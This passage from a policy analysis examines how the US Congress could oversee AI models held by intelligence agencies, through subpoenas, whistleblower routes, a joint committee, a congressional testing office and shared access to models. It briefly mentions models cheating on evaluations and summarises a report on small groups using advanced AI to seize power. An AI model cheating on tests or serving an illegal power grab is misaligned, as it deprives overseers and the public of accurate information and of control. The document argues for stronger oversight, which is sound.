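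In 2010 the staff noticed that documents were missing. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in 2014 that CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more that May. The CIA first denied removing them, then gave shifting explanations, and eventually apologized. The White House also held back about 9,400 documents while it considered whether to claim executive privilege, but it never claimed the privilege or handed them over.

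The committee's staff had also found an internal CIA review of the same records on the network. Feinstein said that the review supported some of the committee's findings, including ones that the agency officially disputed in 2013. The CIA suspected that the staff had obtained the review improperly, so it searched the committee's side of the network in early 2014 and asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had broken the law. The CIA's inspector general later found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files and that agency security staff had read some aides' emails. Director John Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders, but nobody was prosecuted and a review board recommended no discipline.

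The inquiry produced far more detail than a briefing could have. Staff could read the original cables and compare what the CIA had told Congress with what its officers had written at the time. A committee with similar access to an NSA model evaluation could check the summary against the logs of each attempt and find out whether the testers had counted failures or cheating differently from what the summary suggested.

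But the committee took almost six years to go from its first vote to a public summary. It had also agreed to use a network controlled by the agency it was investigating. A committee examining AI test logs would do better to get a complete copy in its own secure rooms, although large logs and the software to read them might be hard to move. If it had to use the NSA's network, it could ask for a record of every file removed and an outside check on who had looked at its work.

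### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies have inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct and report to both Congress and the agency's head. Their cleared staff work inside the agency, so an inspector general could review the NSA's AI tests even while a committee is still seeking access. An agency head, or the Secretary of Defense in the NSA's case, can block an investigation on national security grounds but must tell Congress why. The President can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with the intelligence community's inspector general in 2020.

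A whistleblower can start the process. Suppose an NSA tester believes that the director misled a committee about the score in Case A. A 1998 law lets employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity to an inspector general. This can include lying to Congress about such an activity or deliberately withholding important facts from Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

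If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the tester can go to the committees directly, but must first ask how to do so securely. Under the existing procedure, the agency's head provides that guidance, but might be the subject of the complaint and could fail to give it. Section 306 of the pending Senate bill would require the inspector general to provide the guidance within seven days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees. Wyden welcomed the change in his minority views.

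The same section would not help a whistleblower who wants to keep the complaint from the agency's head. On 20 May Wyden proposed an amendment with wider protections. He said the committee's earlier bills had included them, in some cases for five years. The committee rejected the amendment by 8 votes to 9, with all nine Republicans voting against it, and the committee's report does not give their reasons. An agency head can reasonably want to know when classified material is about to leave the agency, but the inspector general could advise on handling it without passing on the details of the complaint.

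Section 608 of the bill might give whistleblowers some indirect protection. It would require an intelligence agency to tell the intelligence committees when it asks the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against a current or former intelligence employee. If the employee was also a whistleblower, the committees could look for signs of retaliation.

These routes have the same gap as the duty to inform the committees, because an urgent concern must involve an intelligence activity. In 2019 the Office of Legal Counsel decided that the Ukraine complaint did not qualify because it concerned the President's diplomacy. Congress has since revised the definition of an urgent concern, but the NSA could still argue that testing a company's model is not intelligence work. White House staff in Case D would be worse off, because the Executive Office of the President has no inspector general.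 Testers at an AI company would also fall outside the 1998 law unless they worked on a contract for an intelligence agency.

### After January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker, and Senate Democrats have reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader. If the party follows its usual practice, Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, would become chairs of those committees. Raskin and Garcia would also become committee chairs and could then reissue their October letter as a subpoena.

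| Step | Who decides in Congress from January | What the executive still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Democratic chairs and committee majorities | Whether to hand over its documents |
| Criminal contempt | A majority of either chamber | Whether to prosecute |
| Lawsuit | The House's Democratic leadership, or the Senate within its narrower statute | The documents, until a court rules |
| Confirming nominees | The Senate's Democratic majority | Whether to rely on acting officials |
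| Conditions on funds | Both chambers, with 60 votes in the Senate for most bills | Whether to sign or veto |

Wyden's whistleblower amendment would probably pass in committee, since every Democrat and the independent on the committee voted for it in May. Enacting it would be harder, because Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and are well short in both chambers of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

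After the election, executive officials will still hold the classified files and control most read-ins to classified programs, security clearances for the new chairs' aides, and the NSA's test reports. Trump's November instruction that contractors coordinate with the White House could also slow the committees' requests to AI developers.

The testing framework would be a sensible first document to subpoena. Because of the lawsuit, a chair can identify it by title, date and length, so the administration could not claim that the request was too vague or too much work. A House committee could send one subpoena to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which listed the document in its index, and another to a company that reviewed it in August. The seven-page framework might explain how a model enters testing and what companies agree to. The committee would still have to ask the NSA separately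 for the scores.

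## Proposals for a joint AI committee and for Congress's own access to models

A subpoena or a funding condition can only get Congress information that the executive branch already has and may not want to share. Congress could also depend less on the executive by creating a committee with a legal right to be informed about AI, hiring its own testers, or using the same models as the executive. It has created a similar committee before, for nuclear energy.

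### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear research and weapons production under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee, with no more than five members from either chamber belonging to the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Pentagon for all matters related to developing or using atomic energy, and required other agencies to provide nuclear information on request.

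The Pentagon's duty depended on the subject, so the department could not avoid it by arguing that a weapon was a capability rather than an activity. A similar law on government-held AI models would cover the NSA's test in Case A, where an unreleased commercial model breaks into well-defended networks, and would still apply if NIST ran the test instead.

The committee could write legislation, which is unusual for a joint committee. It sent matching bills to both chambers, and its members usually negotiated any differences between the versions that passed. From 1963 it authorized the Commission's whole budget. Certain nuclear agreements also had to be submitted to the committee for a waiting period, typically 30 days, before they took effect. Congress could copy that waiting period for AI, but it could not give a committee a veto over an agency's decision to use a model. In *INS v. Chadha*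 (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress must pass a law to overturn an executive decision.

The committee hired its own staff and outside consultants, and its members also inspected weapons in person. In late 1960 several of them went to see American nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied aircraft standing ready with American bombs attached and, in some places, a single American sentry guarding them. Their report helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks for the weapons. An accurate briefing on the custody rules might not have revealed how little there was to stop the pilots from taking off with the bombs.

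The committee also knew about the hydrogen bomb when most of Congress did not. In late 1949 officials secretly debated whether to build one, and Chairman Brien McMahon and his staff director, William Borden, urged President Truman to go ahead. But the committee did not always use its rights. In its early years it chose not to ask how many atomic bombs the country had, although it was helping to decide how many more to make.

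The committee's record on secrecy was mixed. In November 1949 one of its members, Senator Edwin Johnson, revealed on television that American scientists were working on a far more powerful bomb. The committee's staff later wrote a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb and sent it to the physicist John Wheeler to check. He lost it on an overnight train in January 1953, and investigators never found it.

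Critics complained most about the committee's closeness to the Commission. Many members wanted more weapons, nuclear submarines and power stations, and they often criticized the Commission for moving too slowly. The Commission both promoted and regulated civilian reactors, an obvious conflict of interest, yet the committee supported this arrangement for years. Few other legislators knew enough to challenge the committee. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

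In 1974 Congress split the Commission into a regulator and a research agency, which left the joint committee without the single agency it had been designed to oversee. Other committees wanted a share of energy policy, and several senior members of the joint committee left Congress after the 1976 election. The House removed the joint committee's power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished the committee later that year.

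An AI committee would face a harder task because dozens of agencies use models that private companies build. It could also become an advocate for the technology in the same way, especially if its members saw their main job as helping the United States stay ahead of China.

### The 2026 proposals

Several Democrats have asked for a new committee on AI. On 9 September Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee that would begin work in the next Congress. Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar request on 24 September. He wanted the committee to hold hearings, coordinate the Senate's AI work and recommend policy, and he argued that AI was moving faster than Congress's "technical capacity" to evaluate it (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, MeriTalk).

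Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, asking them to consider a select committee with "power and resources". One of the candidates, Senator Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026) describes the joint committee as one of three steps in his AI plan, along with passing bipartisan AI bills and strengthening oversight by existing committees. Van Hollen lost the leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports a new committee.

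The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also supports a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*. House Democrats were considering a select committee of their own in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. But in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

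Senators who lead existing committees have been cautious too. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wants to "see the specifics". According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". His objection would apply to a copy of the atomic energy committee, but Luján and Van Hollen have proposed something weaker. Van Hollen's committee would leave legislation to the existing committees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid To Replace Chuck Schumer*.

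That concession might win over some chairs, but the new committee would lose much of its influence. The Atomic Energy Commission had good reason to answer a committee that wrote its laws and authorized its budget. An AI committee without those powers would need some other way to make agencies cooperate, such as subpoenas.

A joint AI committee's access to secrets is a larger problem. Luján did not specify its jurisdiction in detail, and Hickenlooper's letter does not mention classified information. The laws on intelligence, covert action and special access programs name the committees that officials must inform, and a new AI committee would not be among them. Either chamber can create a select committee by its own vote, although opponents in the Senate could filibuster the resolution. Congress would have to pass a law to give the committee a legal right to information like the one in the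 Atomic Energy Act, and President Trump could veto it.

Until then, the committee could take its members from the Intelligence, Armed Services and Appropriations committees. Someone who sat on both the AI committee and Armed Services might recognize that a model in a Pentagon targeting program was the same one an intelligence agency used. But that member could not discuss a compartment with colleagues who had not been read into it. Officials might also brief the new committee and then claim that they had informed Congress, even though the committees with power over their budgets had heard nothing.

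A joint committee can also reduce the number of legislators who know a secret. In the 1980s Representative Henry Hyde proposed replacing the two intelligence committees with one joint committee, partly to prevent leaks. Opponents worried that Congress would lose a second, independent look at the agencies. Adding an AI committee to the existing ones would avoid that loss, but it would not improve secrecy.

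Some alternatives would be easier to set up. A new House caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen members from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to investigate AI failures with help from members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. But a caucus is an informal group, so it cannot issue subpoenas, and officials have no duty to brief it.

Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, partly modeled on the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. That commission had subpoena power and a cleared staff, but still spent months negotiating over the President's daily intelligence briefs, and only a few of its members and staff could read the main collection. A commission on AI could quickly recommend better reporting laws, but it would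 then close, and someone else would have to follow the next generation of models.

Any new body would also have to decide how much of its work to do in public. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticizes the nine private AI forums that Schumer held in 2023, which left no comprehensive public record. It attributes the failure of several AI bills partly to the lack of public hearings. A committee handling NSA test results would have to hold some sessions in private, but it could question officials in public about how they set their thresholds and what they report to Congress.

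### The House Intelligence Committee's report

The House Intelligence Committee issued a report on emerging threats at the start of September 2026. It warned that failing to imagine what adversaries could do with AI might lead to a disaster on the scale of September 11, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe, U.S. House Panel Warns* (2026). The article describes AI as a tool for cyberattacks, propaganda and gathering information. It mentions no recommendation to change what Congress may see.

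Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University testified to the committee that before the 2001 attacks the government had failed to connect information "scattered across institutional seams". He recommended investing in AI, deploying it and denying the same capabilities to China. His point about scattered information applies equally to Congress's own committees.

In 2004, the September 11 commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested two possible remedies, neither of which Congress adopted. One was a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and the other was a single committee in each chamber with power over both intelligence policy and spending.

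### A testing office that works for Congress

A committee with full access to the NSA's files would still depend on the NSA's tests. The main proposals for more testing would keep it in the executive branch. A bipartisan House draft bill would give the Commerce Department's AI center $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Another bill would create a program in the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate AI's nuclear risks, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026).

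The Commerce center's recent troubles show why Congress might want testers of its own. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). A director hired in April lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Critics of the center's new informal link to the White House fear that officials could change or suppress its findings. Others think the link could bring the center more attention and money.

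Congress once had its own technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised committees from the early 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Senators and representatives from both parties sat on its board in equal numbers. In 1988 the office studied the Reagan administration's plan for a missile defense system and found a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The Pentagon kept some of the study's chapters out of the public version after a security review, but the office gave Congress a judgment independent of the program's managers.

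An AI testing office could have a similar board and a few dozen cleared specialists. Its first challenge would be to get the models. Developers could volunteer them, as they do for the NSA, and Congress could require agencies to provide the versions their staff use. For an unreleased model, the office would need access during or soon after the NSA's 30-day period.

The office would then repeat some of the agency's tasks and add others that neither the agency nor the developer had seen. If its scores differed greatly from the NSA's, the two teams could compare their tools, numbers of attempts and scoring rules to find the reason. An office too small to run difficult tests could pay a national laboratory or an independent organization to run them. The laboratory would be less independent, because most depend on the Energy Department for money.

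In Case A the office could check whether the model broke into the practice networks without human help. The office would be most useful when an agency reported that a model had fallen just below the threshold, since a committee has little other way to check a reassuring result. The office could not itself decide whether a model counted as a covered frontier model under Trump's order, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions.

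The office would also need protection from foreign spies. Its records would show which models could attack which kinds of systems, and a spy who stole a copy of a model could run it without any safeguards. The office could reduce the risk of model theft by testing on the developer's or agency's computers, but whoever ran those computers could then see Congress's questions and adjust the model before the next test.

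Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national security lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why access to an agency's papers may not be enough. She treats the secrecy around national security agencies as one black box. Many AI systems are a second, because even the people who run them cannot fully explain their outputs. When an agency uses such a system in secret, Congress has more trouble checking whether the agency is acting lawfully and competently. The agency's own officials may also be unable to explain its decisions.

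Case B, in which a model ranks intercepted messages, has both problems. Even with every document about the system, the intelligence committees might not know why it ranked one message above another. Testers could change a name or the language in a sample message and see whether the ranking changed. This could reveal a bias that the agency had missed, though it would not explain the model's reasoning.

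Testers could not examine a ranking system if its use were kept secret from them. In a 2023 *Lawfare* article, Deeks suggested a law for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action statute, that would require presidential approval and notice to Congress. Such a law would work well alongside a testing office, because testers would learn from the notices which systems to ask for.

### Access to the same models as the executive

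Congress could also give itself the right to use any model that the executive branch uses. When an agency or White House office got access to a government-held model, a secure facility in Congress would get access to the same version. Members and cleared aides could then try it on their own questions instead of relying on demonstrations that officials choose.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, gives a reason for this kind of sharing. People who seize power illegally have usually needed help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse. The report warns that advanced AI could replace many of these people. A small group with exclusive access to it might also gain a large advantage in areas like strategy, hacking and weapons development.

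Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI capabilities among several independent groups and being open about what the systems can do. They also want governments to build technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive. Their argument concerns AI much more capable than the models of early 2025. They analyze what could happen and offer no evidence that any official is planning it. But the remedy would take years to set up, so Congress could reasonably start before the danger was obvious.

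Equal access would help most in Case D, where White House staff use an advanced model to predict and influence votes in Congress. Party leaders could ask the same model how the White House was likely to bargain, or which arguments it would probably recommend for persuading a hesitant senator. Their predictions might be worse because they would not see the prompts White House staff had written or the private information staff had given the model, but they would at least know what kind of help the White House had. Both parties would need access, because a majority that supported the President might have little interest in checking how he used the model.

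Giving congressional aides access to the models would probably create a greater security risk than giving it to a testing office. Even if each representative and senator could nominate only one aide, more than 500 aides could use the models, compared with a few dozen testers. A version without safeguards could help an aide break into a network or write malicious software. Congress could limit that version to the testing office and give everyone else a version with safeguards, but then most members would no longer have quite the same model as the executive.

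Congress would also have to decide who runs the service. If an agency ran it, its staff could read what legislators asked about that agency, and the CIA's search of Senate files in 2014 suggests a promise not to look might not be enough. If Congress ran its own copy, it would have to protect the model from theft. A developer could run the service and give the usage records only to Congress, but the developer would then know which of its weaknesses interested legislators.

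The arrangements would reach different parts of what the executive knows:

| What may be secret | Joint committee with atomic-energy rights | Testing office | Same models as the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models an agency has | Yes | Only those it receives | Yes, if the agency follows the rule |
| How the models scored | Yes | Produces its own scores | Rough impressions only |
| How the testers got the scores | Yes, on request | Partly, by comparing results | No |
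| What the agency uses the models for | Yes | Not without separate notice | No |
| What its lawyers concluded | Possibly, but the executive may claim privilege | No | No |

A joint committee could in theory have the widest scope, but without testers it would have to rely on what officials told it. Neither testers nor equal access to the models would reveal a secret legal opinion. To learn of one, Congress would still need officials to have a duty to report legal interpretations, and leverage over those who ignore that duty.

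### Whether wider access would improve oversight

Some critics of wider access worry that it would create more risks without improving oversight. A new office and hundreds of new users would give foreign intelligence services more people to recruit. Agencies might also run fewer tests if they expected Congress to repeat them and publicize any embarrassing differences in the results. Tests by amateurs could give members false reassurance.

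The political scientist Amy Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* (2011) supports a related objection, that much of the weakness in intelligence oversight comes from Congress itself. She found that voters rarely reward members for oversight, that few members arrive with relevant expertise, and that committees protect their control over budgets even when this makes oversight worse. The resistance to a new AI committee fits her account, as does the atomic energy committee's decision not to ask how many bombs there were, even though its members had a legal right to know.

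The inspection of NATO bases is a good counterexample. Members who had access, a technical expert and enough interest to travel found a danger, and their finding led to a change in the weapons. Zegart's argument supports giving Congress's testers permanent posts and a duty to report more than it supports denying them access. Permanent testers could keep working when members lost interest, although no testing office could make a committee act on its findings.

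Congress could try this at low risk by starting with models already on sale. A small office could test them for a year, publish its methods and brief the committees on the results. A leak would do little harm because the models would not be secret. The committees could then see whether they had used the results before deciding whether to give the office access to the NSA's models.
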